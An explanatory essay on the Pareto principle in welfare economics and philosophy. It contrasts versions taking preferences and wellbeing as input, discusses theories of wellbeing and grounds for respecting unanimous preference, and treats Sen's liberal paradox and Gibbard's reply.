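# Pareto Principles over Preferences and over Wellbeing

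## What the Pareto principle says and the two inputs it can take

The Pareto principle is a rule for judging which of two options is better for a group of people. In its simplest form it runs: if everyone ranks x above y, x is better for the group. The name comes from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923). Welfare economics, the branch of economics that evaluates policies and states of society, treats the principle as a basic assumption, and so does social choice theory, which studies how individual rankings can combine into a collective one. Moral and political philosophers often borrow it. (The "80–20 rule", which also bears Pareto's name, is a different thing.)

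"Everyone ranks x above y" can mean that everyone prefers x to y, or that x is better than y for each person, whatever that person happens to prefer. The principle is preference-Pareto if its input is people's actual preferences, and welfare-Pareto if its input is their wellbeing. Wellbeing, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The two versions give the same verdicts when people want what is good for them, but their verdicts can differ when people don't.

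### The formal statements

Social choice theorists start from a set of people and a set of alternatives, such as policies, allocations of goods or whole states of society. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, each person i has a preference ordering Rᵢ, and x Rᵢ y means that i weakly prefers x to y, or likes x at least as much as y. If i weakly prefers x to y but not y to x, then i strictly prefers x to y, written x Pᵢ y. If i weakly prefers each to the other, then i is indifferent between them, written x Iᵢ y. The same letters without a subscript stand for the ranking made by the social observer, whoever ranks the options for the group. So x P y means that x is better for the group than y, and x I y means that the two are equally good for the group.

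Welfare-Pareto needs another relation for each person. The economist Edward Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, gives everyone a preference relation and an "interest" relation Wᵢ, where x Wᵢ y means x provides for i's interest at least as well as y. Its strict part is Vᵢ ("better for i") and its symmetric part is Eᵢ ("equally good for i"). Green has in mind notions of wellbeing that an index of measurements could capture, but the same symbols work for any notion.

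| Form | Preference-Pareto: if | Welfare-Pareto: if | then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | x Pᵢ y for every i | x Vᵢ y for every i | x P y |
| Strong | x Rᵢ y for every i, and x Pⱼ y for at least one j | x Wᵢ y for every i, and x Vⱼ y for at least one j | x P y |
| Indifference | x Iᵢ y for every i | x Eᵢ y for every i | x I y |

The strong form is a stronger claim because it requires less agreement. Suppose two residents want a bridge and a third does not care either way. The strong form implies that building the bridge is better, while the weak form does not rank the options because it requires a strict preference from all three.

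Welfare-Pareto goes by several names. The philosopher John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, calls it the "principle of personal good". Under this principle, one option is better than another if it is better for one person and at least as good for every person, and two options are equally good if they are equally good for each person. This combines the strong form and the indifference form, and Broome describes it as a translation of the Pareto principle into the terminology of betterness. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls his version the "principle of compatible welfare", under which the social observer should take x whenever x brings more welfare than y to all members of society.

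The columns do not match exactly. Preference orderings are assumed to be complete, so a person always prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. Green does not assume this of interests at the outset. Life as a monk and life as a surgeon might be so different that neither is better for a given person, yet they are not equally good. "No one fares worse under x" is then a weaker condition than "everyone fares at least as well under x", and the table uses the stronger condition.

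All these comparisons are made within a single life. The observer has to know whether x is better than y for Ann and whether it is better for Ben, but not whether Ann gains more than Ben or is better off than he is. However, neither version ranks two options when people's preferences or interests conflict over them. If a new hospital greatly benefits a million residents, all of whom want it, and slightly harms one who does not, neither version ranks building it above not building it. An observer who relies only on unanimity gets a ranking that is transitive (if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z) but leaves many pairs of options unranked.

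The principle gives only a sufficient condition for betterness, and the world rarely meets it, so Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, calls the principle "fairly useless" as a moral theory. Its influence comes from its use as a constraint on fuller theories. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more alternatives, no method of combining preference orderings can satisfy all of five conditions, one of which is the weak form of the principle over preferences. John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, in the version Broome prefers, combines the principle of personal good with the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, to derive that overall value is a sum with one term for each person. Whether the principle takes preferences or wellbeing as its input therefore matters beyond the rare cases of unanimity.

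### Three kinds of theory about wellbeing

Whether preference and wellbeing can differ depends on what wellbeing is. Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, as Derek Parfit does in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The usual objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes it, the machine would give a person whatever experiences she thought most valuable, such as that of writing a great novel, for the rest of her life, without her knowing she was in it. Someone who refuses the machine because she wants to actually write the novel may prefer what hedonism counts as worse for her. So under hedonism, preference-Pareto and welfare-Pareto agree only to the extent that people prefer whatever gives them the better balance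 of pleasure over pain.

Desire theorists, or preferencists, hold that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. In the simplest version, one state of affairs is better for a person than another if and only if she prefers it. Rᵢ and Wᵢ are then the same relation for everyone, so the two versions of the Pareto principle are the same. Broome reports that this simple version has few defenders, because people form preferences hastily, imprudently or on bad information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an angry boy who wants to shoot himself in retaliation for his mother forbidding him to go to a nightclub. It is hard to believe that his life goes best if he does. Most desire theorists therefore look to desires over a whole life, or to what the person would want if she were rational and well informed. On such a theory, preference-Pareto and welfare-Pareto coincide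 only where people's actual preferences match the ones the theory counts.

A preference is satisfied when what the person prefers comes about, even if she feels no satisfaction. In Broome's example, a parent prefers that her children prosper after her death. If they do, her preference is satisfied, but she feels no satisfaction because she is dead.

Objective list theorists hold that things such as knowledge and friendship make a life better in ways that neither pleasure nor desire fully explains. Critics find this elitist because it seems to allow that something can be good for people who neither enjoy nor want it. Some theorists reply with a hybrid theory, in which the listed goods benefit a person only when they also please her or satisfy one of her desires. Again, the theory does not guarantee that people will prefer what is better for them.

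Broome points out that an economist who assumes that a thing is better for a person if and only if she prefers it may instead be assuming that people work out what is better for them and prefer it for that reason. This assumption is compatible with all three families. But it is a claim about how people behave, and one person who knowingly prefers what is worse for her is enough to refute it as a universal law.

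### How economics merged the two versions

In the 1870s, W. S. Jevons brought Bentham's ideas into economics and expressed his theory in terms of pleasure and pain. In the early twentieth century, economists switched to preferences, which gave a neater theory and which they claimed could be observed, unlike pleasure and pain. But utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about the greatest total of wellbeing, requires comparing different people's wellbeing, and preferences seemed to provide no basis for doing so. Many economists therefore gave up utilitarianism, and Broome describes the Pareto principle as the small residue that it left in welfare economics.

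This history explains why economists wanted a principle that avoids comparisons between people, but not why its input should be preferences, since welfare-Pareto avoids such comparisons too. The argument for using preferences was that they can be observed, which is a reason to treat them as evidence about wellbeing but not to equate the two.

Economists use "utility" in two senses, which made the gap between preferences and wellbeing easy to miss. In a social welfare function W(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ), which measures how good a state of affairs is, each utility uᵢ stands for a person's wellbeing. Elsewhere in economic theory, utility is just a number that represents preferences, so by definition x has more utility than y for a person if and only if she prefers x to y. Broome argues that this double use encouraged economists to slide from what people prefer to what is good for them.

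Some economists explicitly equated preference with welfare. J. de V. Graaff wrote in 1957 that "a person's welfare map is defined to be identical with his preference map". Paul Samuelson was more careful in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947). He described it as an "extreme assumption", rooted in Western individualism, that individual preferences are to "count", so that a change that moves one person up in her own ordering also moves society up in the social ordering. He added that law and custom rarely go so far, since even sane adults are not allowed to eat and drink whatever they think best or sell themselves to consume more now. Samuelson's assumption only requires the observer to respect people's preferences, which one can do while believing that those preferences are often bad for the people who have them.

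Mongin calls Graaff's sentence "an extraordinary pronouncement" and takes Samuelson's passage to show that economists state the principle in terms of preferences and do not defend it. He thinks economists still do this. They often claim that a new market increases overall welfare in a wide range of circumstances, but he argues that they have shown only that everyone would rather have the economy with the market than without it. His main target in the paper is unanimity between people whose reasons differ, but he first separates preference from welfare, and that separation does not depend on his argument about unanimity.

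Economists have tended to suspect that anyone who separates a person's good from her preferences is a paternalist who wants to overrule people for their own benefit. Broome (1991), in *Weighing goods*, answers that a person's good "may or may not be determined by her preferences", and that a theory of good covers both possibilities. A preferencist can accept every formula in the welfare column of the table, though she will add that the column repeats the preference column.

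### Two smokers

Suppose a town of two smokers has two possible policies. Under x tobacco is cheap, and under y a heavy tax makes it expensive. Both people prefer x, but under y both would smoke less and have better lives on the whole. Mongin uses the phrase "on the whole" of a smoker who prefers to continue although stopping would be better for him, and it already allows for the frustration of going without.

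Under Preference-Pareto, x P₁ y and x P₂ y imply x P y, so cheap tobacco is better for the group. Under Welfare-Pareto, y V₁ x and y V₂ x imply y P x, so the tax is better. A strict ranking cannot place each option above the other, so an observer cannot accept both principles without restriction. The weak form of each principle is enough to produce the contradiction. It requires no uncertainty, no conflict between the two people, and no mistake by either about what smoking does.

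One could deny that the case is possible and say, as Graaff does, that cheap tobacco must be better for the smokers because they prefer it. This keeps both principles but means rejecting the common view that people sometimes want what is bad for them. Anyone who holds that view has to restrict or abandon at least one of the principles, and the example does not show which.

Opposite rankings are the extreme case. Suppose instead that the second smoker is robust enough to fare better with cheap tobacco. Both smokers still prefer x, so preference-Pareto still ranks x above y. But x is now worse for the first smoker and better for the second, so welfare-Pareto does not rank the two. In a large population this partial mismatch is likely to be more common, since it takes only one person whose preference and wellbeing diverge. It is also easier to overlook, because an observer who relies on the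 unanimous preference never has to weigh the first smoker's loss against the second's gain. An observer who looks at wellbeing must weigh them to reach a verdict.

### What is better and what may be done

The two principles contradict each other because both rank the options as better or worse for the group. Getting from a ranking to an action requires a further premise, and Broome names the usual one, consequentialism, which holds that one should do the available act with the best consequences. A person who rejects consequentialism can hold that the tax would be better for both smokers and that no government may impose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes more generally that a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, and that someone could combine a highly elitist account of wellbeing with a strict ban on paternalistic interference.

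Writers do not always separate the steps. Mongin words his compatible welfare principle as a rule about which option the observer should take. Arrow's formulas can describe either a voting method or a planner's ranking of states by desirability. Votes are not even a reliable sign of preference because, as Mongin notes, a whole electorate might vote strategically for a candidate whom some of them rank last. Broome rejects preference-Pareto because it mixes claims about what should come about with claims about what is good.

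John Stuart Mill's liberalism provides an example of a principle that is only about permission. On Green's reading, Mill would permit a group to make a change that its members favour as long as the change does not damage the interests of anyone outside the group. In symbols, a move from y to x is permissible if there is a group J such that x Rᵢ y for everyone in J, x Pⱼ y for at least one of them, and x Wₖ y for everyone outside J. The two smokers make up the whole town, so there are no outsiders and the principle permits them to have their cheap tobacco, but it does not imply that having it is good for them.

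Green proves that Mill's principle permits exactly the changes that preference-Pareto favours if people's preferences are tied closely enough to their interests and the range of possible states is rich enough. Without that richness, the two principles can diverge widely. In his four-person example, the possible states lie along a line. Two people prefer to move right but would benefit from moving left, while the other two prefer to move left but would benefit from moving right. No move has unanimous support, but Mill's principle permits moves in either direction because each move satisfies the preferences of one pair and serves the interests of the other. Permission to move from one state to another therefore doesn't imply that the second is better, since moves both ways can be permitted but two states can't each be better than the other.

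## Why unanimous preference might bind

A group may be free to do what all its members want even if the result is worse for them. Anyone who accepts preference-Pareto must therefore explain why unanimous preference also settles what is better. Writers offer three grounds. On the constitutive view, wellbeing consists in having one's preferences satisfied, so what everyone prefers is better for everyone. On the evidential view, preferences are fallible signs of wellbeing. On the authority view, people are entitled to decide their shared affairs, and when they all want the same thing, nobody has a complaint about getting it.

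If people know what their options are and want what is good for them, it makes little difference which of the three grounds one chooses. The grounds have different implications for the principle when people's preferences are defective.

### Preference satisfaction as wellbeing

If the constitutive view is right, preference-Pareto needs no separate defence because it is the same principle as welfare-Pareto. Economists also have a practical motive for holding the view. In *On Sense and Preference*, the philosopher James Fanciullo describes a received view on which people choose what they prefer and are better off when they get it, which lets economists measure changes in wellbeing by observing choices. He suspects that this convenience may be the only reason to hold the received view.

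False beliefs are a problem for the view. Suppose everyone in a village prefers a new well to the old one, not knowing that the new well contains arsenic. They get the new well and fall ill. On the simplest constitutive view, they are all better off because they have what they preferred.

A defender can answer that the villagers wanted the new well only because they wanted clean water, and that this deeper preference is what counts. This is a sensible claim about wellbeing, but it means that the villagers' ranking of the wells is the reverse of the ranking by wellbeing, so the two versions of the Pareto principle again favor different wells. Informed-preference theories, which Fumagalli (2025) defends in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, have the same consequence.

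Preferences about remote matters are a problem even when nobody is mistaken. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without Parfit's knowledge. If satisfying any preference makes a person's life better, the cure made Parfit's life better, which is hard to believe. Now suppose everyone in a town has such a wish about someone on another continent. Preference-Pareto implies that the cure is better for the town, although nothing in any resident's life has changed. One response is to count only people's preferences about their own lives, but a unanimous preference may rest on the preferences this excludes.

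Requiring people to be rational does not solve the problem either. Fanciullo points out that someone may prefer to suffer a harm in another person's place without being irrational, so a perfectly rational version of her might prefer it too. Satisfying that preference need not make her any better off.

In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2011) concludes that preference satisfaction does not constitute wellbeing, even when the preferences are informed and rational. He notes that much depends on what "preference" means. If it meant a ranking of options by how much a person expected to benefit from them, people would by definition prefer what they believed was good for them, and they would be right whenever their expectations were correct. But economists use the word for a total ranking, which reflects everything that matters to a person, including her duties.

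Hausman gives the example of Jill, who would like wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband she would stay sober. She prefers wine in the everyday sense, in which her promise competes with her preference, but she prefers water in the total sense, which already takes the promise into account. Neither sense suits the constitutive view. If everyday preferences determined wellbeing, keeping a promise one would rather break would always make one worse off, and Hausman thinks doing right should not always be bad for people in this position. If total preferences determined wellbeing, doing one's duty would make one better off whenever one chose to do it, however great the sacrifice.

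Fanciullo explains the two senses differently. Someone who loathes the dentist but goes anyway has a "behavioural" preference for going, meaning she is disposed to go, and a "genuine" preference for staying away, meaning she is attracted to staying away. He argues that choices always reveal behavioural preferences, and that a person gains at least some wellbeing whenever a genuine preference seems to her to be satisfied. Since neither kind is closely tied to both choice and wellbeing, an economist who sees everyone choose x may conclude that everyone preferred x in the behavioural sense, but needs a further argument to conclude that x is better for anyone.

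The constitutive view also matters to arguments that use the principle as a premise, such as Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's theorem about fairness and the weak Pareto principle. If the view is false, a policy that goes against everyone's preferences may not be worse for everyone.

### Preferences as evidence of wellbeing

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, accept that people's preferences are not always self-interested and that false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. They still defend welfare economics, arguing that when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them. An economist can then rely on preferences without a philosophical theory of wellbeing.

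The philosopher Gil Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out Hausman's later, fuller list of conditions. A person's choices are evidence of what is good for her if she has true beliefs about the feasible alternatives, judges competently what is conducive to her wellbeing, and aims her choices at her wellbeing. Someone might drink a glass of water containing arsenic because she does not know what arsenic is, or because she is in a frail state and misjudges whether death would be good for her. She might also drink it because her death is the only way to convince the authorities that millions of people have arsenic in their water. In each case a different condition fails, so her choice is poor evidence of what is good for her.

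Hersch also mentions a smoker who knows she can stop, judges correctly that smoking is bad for her and keeps smoking out of weakness of will. She is not aiming at her own wellbeing when she chooses to smoke. If the two smokers who prefer cheap tobacco are like her, their agreement is not good evidence that cheap tobacco is better for them.

On this account, preference-Pareto is a rule of thumb that depends on welfare-Pareto. If the conditions hold for everyone, x Pᵢ y is evidence of x Vᵢ y for each person i, and by welfare-Pareto, x Vᵢ y for every i implies x P y. If they do not hold, the inference from preference to welfare fails. Hausman (2012) accepts this consequence in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, holding that there is little reason to satisfy preferences that are not good evidence of welfare.

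Even where the conditions roughly hold, the inference gets weaker as the group grows. Suppose each person's preference has a 95 per cent chance of matching what is better for her, independently of everyone else's. If three people all prefer x, the chance that x is better for all three is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. For ten people it is about 60 per cent, and for a hundred it is below 1 per cent. Each preference is evidence about a different person's life, so the preferences don't reinforce one another as a hundred opinions on a single question might. In the group of a hundred, one would still expect about 95 people to gain and 5 to lose, which may be an excellent reason to favour x. But to use that reason the observer has to weigh some people's gains against other people's losses, and much of the Pareto principle's appeal was that it avoided this.

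The 95 per cent figure is invented, and the real one is unknown. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that more work is needed to show that self-interested preferences are sufficiently reliable evidence of wellbeing, or in some other sense the best evidence we have. One way to show this would be to measure wellbeing by other means and compare the results. But that requires some idea of what to measure, and Hausman and McPherson wanted to avoid relying on a theory of wellbeing.

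Hausman's answer is to use platitudes, such as that enjoyment contributes to wellbeing and illness diminishes it. People accept these whatever their theory of wellbeing, and an economist can use them to check whether people in a certain kind of situation tend to judge well. Hersch points out that where a platitude applies, the economist already knows what is good for people and hardly needs to look at their choices. Choices are useful where no platitude applies, as with whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester, or whether everyone should have to buy health insurance. So he reads Hausman as extrapolating from cases the platitudes cover to other cases that seem similar.

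Hersch's main objection is that the same reasoning supports other measures of wellbeing. It is also a platitude that people can often judge how well their lives are going, which supports the use of life-satisfaction surveys. These surveys can fail too. In one experiment, finding a dime on a copying machine greatly increased people's reported happiness with their lives as a whole. But when the assumptions behind both choices and surveys hold, and the two measures disagree, the evidential account gives no reason to follow the choices rather than the surveys.

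Such disagreements can matter for policy. Richard Easterlin found that income and reported happiness go together within countries, but much more weakly across countries and over time. Other economists dispute this, but if he is right, a government that judges by income may favour different policies from one that judges by life satisfaction.

Hersch also cites Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman's study of colonoscopy patients. The patients' preferences were almost uncorrelated with how long the procedure lasted (0.03), but correlated fairly well (0.67) with an average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes. Patients may therefore prefer a longer procedure with more total pain, provided it ends mildly. If every patient in a ward prefers the longer procedure, preference-Pareto ranks it higher, but welfare-Pareto ranks it lower if wellbeing is a sum of good and bad moments.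 Hausman could reply that these patients are not competent judges here. But that assumes total pain matters more than how a patient remembers the procedure, and platitudes about wellbeing do not settle whether it does.

Even if Hersch is right, the evidential account can still be used where the available measures of wellbeing agree. Where they disagree substantially, he thinks policy-makers have to commit to a theory of wellbeing, rely on pragmatic considerations, or stop trying to promote wellbeing. He allows that following preferences might show more respect for people's autonomy, but that is no reason to think preferences measure wellbeing better.

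### Authority over shared affairs

Respect for autonomy might support preference-Pareto directly. The two smokers can say that tobacco policy in their town is their own business, and evidence about their health does not refute this. Broome calls the idea that links people's preferences with what should come about the "democratic principle". For a unanimous group, it implies that if everyone prefers x, x should come about. Because the principle does not depend on x being good for anyone, it can still apply when people have false beliefs or weak wills that would defeat the evidential view.

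The economist Robert Sugden defends a version of this view that does not require people to have thought much about what they want. Behavioural economists have found that people miscalculate, act on false beliefs and suffer from weakness of will, and some economists conclude that policy should serve the preferences people would have if they were fully rational. Sugden instead wants people to have the opportunity to act on whatever preferences they turn out to have. Fanciullo quotes him as saying that, from each citizen's own viewpoint, "more opportunity for that person is better than less". A person can value this opportunity without expecting her future desires to be stable or well considered, so long as she takes responsibility for what she does with it.

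Fanciullo objects that opportunity is a means to something else. If someone had every possible opportunity but slept through her whole life, it is implausible that her life would go as well as that of someone with the same opportunities and a great deal of satisfaction. This objection is strong if Sugden is explaining what makes lives go well, but weaker if he is describing what people may reasonably ask of the rules they live under, since the sleeper has no complaint about those rules.

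Sugden's view also doesn't quite support preference-Pareto. If everyone in a town prefers all the shops to close on Sundays, preference-Pareto ranks closing above opening. But closing takes an opportunity away from each resident, so an economist who values opportunity for its own sake has a reason to rank opening higher.

The claim that nobody is left with a complaint is less secure than the claim about authority. If an official knew about the arsenic and built the new well anyway, the villagers have a serious complaint against him, and he cannot answer it by pointing out that they all wanted the well. Unanimity rules out only the complaint that he sacrificed one villager's wishes to another's.

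A further difficulty is that people can choose something without preferring it, as Mongin's strategic voters do. When such voters unanimously elect a candidate, democratic sovereignty makes the result legitimate, but the Pareto principle does not apply. Conversely, a tenant might prefer that her landlord repaint her flat but still object if he lets himself in to do it without her agreement. If authority comes from what people decide, knowing their preferences does not give an observer that authority.

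Mongin is also unimpressed by "consumer sovereignty", a doctrine he thinks rests on treating preferences as tastes. He may prefer reading to gymnastics, but it does not follow that he should read at the expense of exercise, or that libraries should get more money. Nor does he think tastes can justify such conclusions just because everyone shares them. A defender of the authority view can accept this about claims on other people's resources, but the smokers are only asking others not to interfere.

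### Broome's hybrid argument

The authority view may well show that the smokers should get their cheap tobacco. Preference-Pareto also implies that cheap tobacco is better for them as a group, and this is the claim Broome rejects. He calls the principle "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it links individual preferences with general good. He thinks one should link preferences with what should come about, or individual good with general good. The possible combinations are these:

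| Input | Conclusion about what is better | Conclusion about what should come about |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Preference-Pareto | Broome's democratic principle |
| Wellbeing | Broome's principle of personal good | Mongin's compatible welfare |

Mongin's principle also moves from a claim about what is better to a claim about what should come about, but a familiar premise connects the two. If x is better for everyone, the principle of personal good implies that x is better overall, and a consequentialist can add that one should bring about what is better. Getting from the democratic principle to preference-Pareto requires the reverse premise, that whatever should come about is better. Someone who believes in the authority of groups has good reason to reject this premise, because a right to decide one's own affairs would be worth little if it covered only good decisions.

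The two smokers show why preferences do not determine general good. Both prefer cheap tobacco, but it is worse for both of them, and they are the whole town. If it is better for the town, something other than their wellbeing must make it so. A defender of preference-Pareto could say that satisfying a preference is good in itself, even when it benefits no one, but would also have to show that this good always outweighs the loss of wellbeing, however large, because the principle has no exceptions.

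The best reply to Broome is to give up the claim about general good. When an economist writes x P y for society, she might only mean that society should choose x over y. This reading fits Samuelson's phrase that individual preferences are to "count", and it makes the principle the democratic principle rather than a hybrid. Accepting it would be a substantial concession, because economists would have to give up the inferences from preference to welfare that Mongin finds them still making about new markets.

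Mongin agrees with Broome that unanimous preference alone is not compelling, but he does not want to exclude every unanimity principle stated in terms of preferences. He proposes that the observer must have reasons for the ranking, drawn only from the members' preferences and their own reasons for them. Bare preferences do not count as reasons. If everyone wants a bridge, the observer has to find out whether they merely like the idea, and whether they have considered how it will redirect trade. Preferences can then bear on what is better when good reasons support them, but the observer can no longer apply the principle knowing only how people rank the options.

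### Shared interests and shared responsibility

Whether a unanimous preference should prevail over the reasons behind it may depend on whose affairs are at stake. *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, by the economist Klaus Nehring (2005), considers groups that make a decision by first settling the questions on which it depends. For example, three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. The law requires damages if and only if he had a duty of care, was negligent and thereby caused the harm.

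| Question | First judge | Second judge | Third judge | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had he a duty of care? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Was he negligent? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did this cause the harm? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does he owe damages? | No | No | No | No |

A majority of the judges accepts each of the three requirements, so the court should award damages if it reasons from its majority findings. But every judge thinks it should not award them. Requiring more than two thirds of the votes on each question would prevent this conflict. Fewer than a third of the judges could then reject any requirement the court accepted, so if the court accepted all three, at least one judge would also have to accept all three and favour damages.

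Suppose a decision depends on four or more criteria, and it takes more than one of them but fewer than all to justify a "yes". Nehring proves that any well-behaved rule that settles each criterion separately will then sometimes overturn a unanimous verdict, unless it makes one person a dictator.

Nehring gives an investment example in which he thinks unanimous preference should bind. Two people would share the profits of a project that returns ten times its cost if two independent events both occur, and nothing otherwise. One person gives the first event a 90 per cent chance and the second a 10 per cent chance, while the other's estimates are the reverse. Each therefore gives the project a 9 per cent chance of success and expects to lose money, since it needs 10 per cent to break even. If they average their estimates, each event has a 50 per cent chance and the project 25 per cent, which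 makes it look excellent.

Nehring thinks the investors should refuse, as they both want to. He assumes they know each other's opinions and have nothing left to discuss. Overruling them would then mean treating their beliefs as defective, and he mentions two defences against this kind of paternalism. On the "pluralist" defence, disagreement does not show that anyone is irrational. On the "liberal" defence, people have a right to make mistakes in matters of their own interest. The liberal defence works even if the investors are wrong, but it supports their right to decide and does not imply that refusing is better for them, so it falls on the same side of Broome's division as the democratic principle.

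Now suppose the two people are trustees who invest on behalf of a child. They have no legitimate stake in the outcome, and responsibility for someone else's money does not include a right to make mistakes with it. Nehring argues that their judgements serve only as information, and that their shared conclusion adds nothing to the estimates each of them based it on. The trustees may therefore have to invest even though neither would do so alone. He acknowledges that this is somewhat paradoxical, because a single trustee with either set of beliefs should refuse.

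This result depends on how the trustees combine their estimates. If they use the geometric mean, each event gets 30 per cent, the project gets 9 per cent, and the conflict disappears. Nehring recognises this, and his case against unanimity among trustees rests on the more general point that their preferences do not matter in themselves. That point is plausible even to someone who would not make the investment.

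The two smokers are like the investors, because they bear the consequences of their own choice. A hospital board that unanimously wants to sell cigarettes to patients is more like the trustees, and its members' agreement does little to justify the policy. Nehring leaves open the case where people share a responsibility but also have legitimate interests of their own. Voters are often in this position, because the policies they choose affect other people's lives as well as their own.

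## Preferences about other people's lives

Voters usually rank policies by their effects on other people as well as on themselves. A voter may want the council to stop a new casino even though she knows it would make no difference to her own life. Preferences like hers, about how other people live or fare, are other-regarding. They need not involve any mistake, but they can lead everyone to prefer x to y when x is better for nobody.

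### Two people and one book

The best-known example comes from the economist Amartya Sen (1970), who imagined two people and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel, in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. We can call them Prude and Lewd, following the legal scholar Chang (2000), who calls them the prude and the lewd in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*. There are three options: Prude reads the book (p), Lewd reads it (l), or nobody does (o).

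| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | o (nobody reads it) | p (Prude reads it) | l (Lewd reads it) |
| Lewd | p (Prude reads it) | l (Lewd reads it) | o (nobody reads it) |

Prude does not want to read the book, but the thought of Lewd enjoying it distresses him so much that he would rather read it himself. Lewd would like to read it, but he would like the thought of Prude's shock and discomfort at reading it even more.

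Sen assumes that each person should have control over his own reading. If two options differ only in whether Lewd reads the book, Lewd's preference settles which is better for society, and the same goes for Prude. The cycle then takes three steps:

1. Options l and o differ only in whether Lewd reads. Lewd prefers l, so l is better than o.
2. Options o and p differ only in whether Prude reads. Prude prefers o, so o is better than p.
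3. Both people prefer p to l, so by the weak form of preference-Pareto, p is better than l.

So p is better than l, l is better than o, and o is better than p. Whichever option society picks, another is better.

Sen proved that no way of ranking options can avoid such cycles, respect the weak Pareto principle, and give even two people control over just one pair of options each, if it must work for every set of preferences people might have. He concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule, though he granted that there is something central in the idea that a community cannot reject what all its members prefer.

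### Whether either reader fares better

Step 3 relies on preferences. Welfare-Pareto supports the same step only if p is better than l for both people.

Suppose each person's wellbeing depends only on what he reads himself. Prude would hate the book, so p is worst for him, and l and o are equally good. Lewd would enjoy it, so l is best for him, and p and o are equally good. Then l is better than p for both of them, although both prefer p.

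| Pair | Control over one's own reading | Preference-Pareto | Welfare-Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| l and o | l is better | no ranking | l is better |
| o and p | o is better | no ranking | o is better |
| p and l | no ranking | p is better | l is better |

On this assumption, welfare-Pareto in its strong form ranks l first, o second and p last. This ranking agrees with each person's control over his own reading, so there is no cycle. The two versions of the Pareto principle rank p and l in opposite orders, even though neither Prude nor Lewd is wrong about the book, about himself or about the other.

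But other people's reading may affect a person's wellbeing too. Suppose that reading the book lowers Prude's wellbeing by 1 unit and knowing that Lewd is reading it lowers it by 3, while Lewd gains 1 from reading it and 3 from knowing that Prude has to. Prude's wellbeing is then 0 under o, −1 under p and −3 under l. Lewd's is 3 under p, 1 under l and 0 under o. For each man, the options rank in the same order by wellbeing as by preference, so p is better than l for both, and the cycle returns with welfare-Pareto in place of preference-Pareto. This fits Sen's later work, in which, Chang reports, he took utility to mean happiness or a person's own conception of his wellbeing.

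Using wellbeing as the input therefore removes the paradox only if the two men's wishes about each other do not affect their own wellbeing. These wishes can exist without the feelings that usually go with them. If neither man will ever find out whether the other has read the book, Prude feels no distress and Lewd no glee, but both may still prefer p to l. A hedonist would then have no reason to think p better for either man. Only the simplest desire theory implies that p is better for both.

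### What Mill would permit

Mill's liberty principle allows a group to do what its members want if this would not damage an outsider's interests. Green stresses that Mill does not count an outsider's mere disapproval as such damage.

Suppose again that Prude's and Lewd's interests depend only on their own reading. Lewd may then pick up the book when nobody has it (o to l), since this does Prude no damage. Prude may put the book down (p to o), since this does Lewd no damage. They may also agree to pass it from Lewd to Prude (l to p). The principle permits none of the reverse moves. The three permitted moves are the steps of Sen's cycle, but they no longer contradict one another because they are permissions and not rankings.

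Unanimity supports only the move from l to p. Mill's principle also supports the moves that one man wants and the other merely disapproves of, and a defender of liberty would care most about these.

Green's theorem that Mill's principle and preference-Pareto coincide under certain conditions does not apply to Prude and Lewd. One condition is that people are "nonpaternalistic", meaning that each person weakly prefers any change that everyone else weakly prefers and that does not harm her own interests. Prude fails this condition because he opposes Lewd's picking up the book, which Lewd wants to do and which does not harm Prude's interests. Lewd likewise fails it by opposing Prude's putting the book down when Prude wants to. Green notes that the term can mislead, since Lewd's malice has little to do with paternalism.

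A further condition, separability, rules out someone who likes others to get richer while they are poorer than he is but resents it once they overtake him. The theorem also requires people to agree on how much a change matters to the person it affects, for example whether a move from a hovel to a cottage does more for him than one from a mansion to a palace. Green shows that when all his conditions hold, nobody is malevolent, so nobody opposes a change that serves everyone's interests at least as well. Prude and Lewd, by contrast, both oppose the move from p to l even though it would serve both their interests better. Mill's principle and unanimity can therefore differ in a community of meddlers, though they coincide where people care about each other's interests in the way Green describes.

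### Trading rights and wanting a preference to count

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 to keep preference-Pareto and make the rights alienable, so that people can waive them. Prude has a reason to waive his right not to read the book. If he insists on it, Lewd is free to read the book, and Prude likes that even less than reading it himself. The two men could sign a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't. Chang defends this solution. He thinks stopping the trade would itself be illiberal, because it would protect the two men from their own preferences.

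Sen objected that Gibbard lets unanimity override rights whenever the two conflict, which puts the meddling part of people's preferences above the part about their own lives. Chang answers that Prude himself, and nobody else, decides that his wish about Lewd's reading matters more than his wish about his own.

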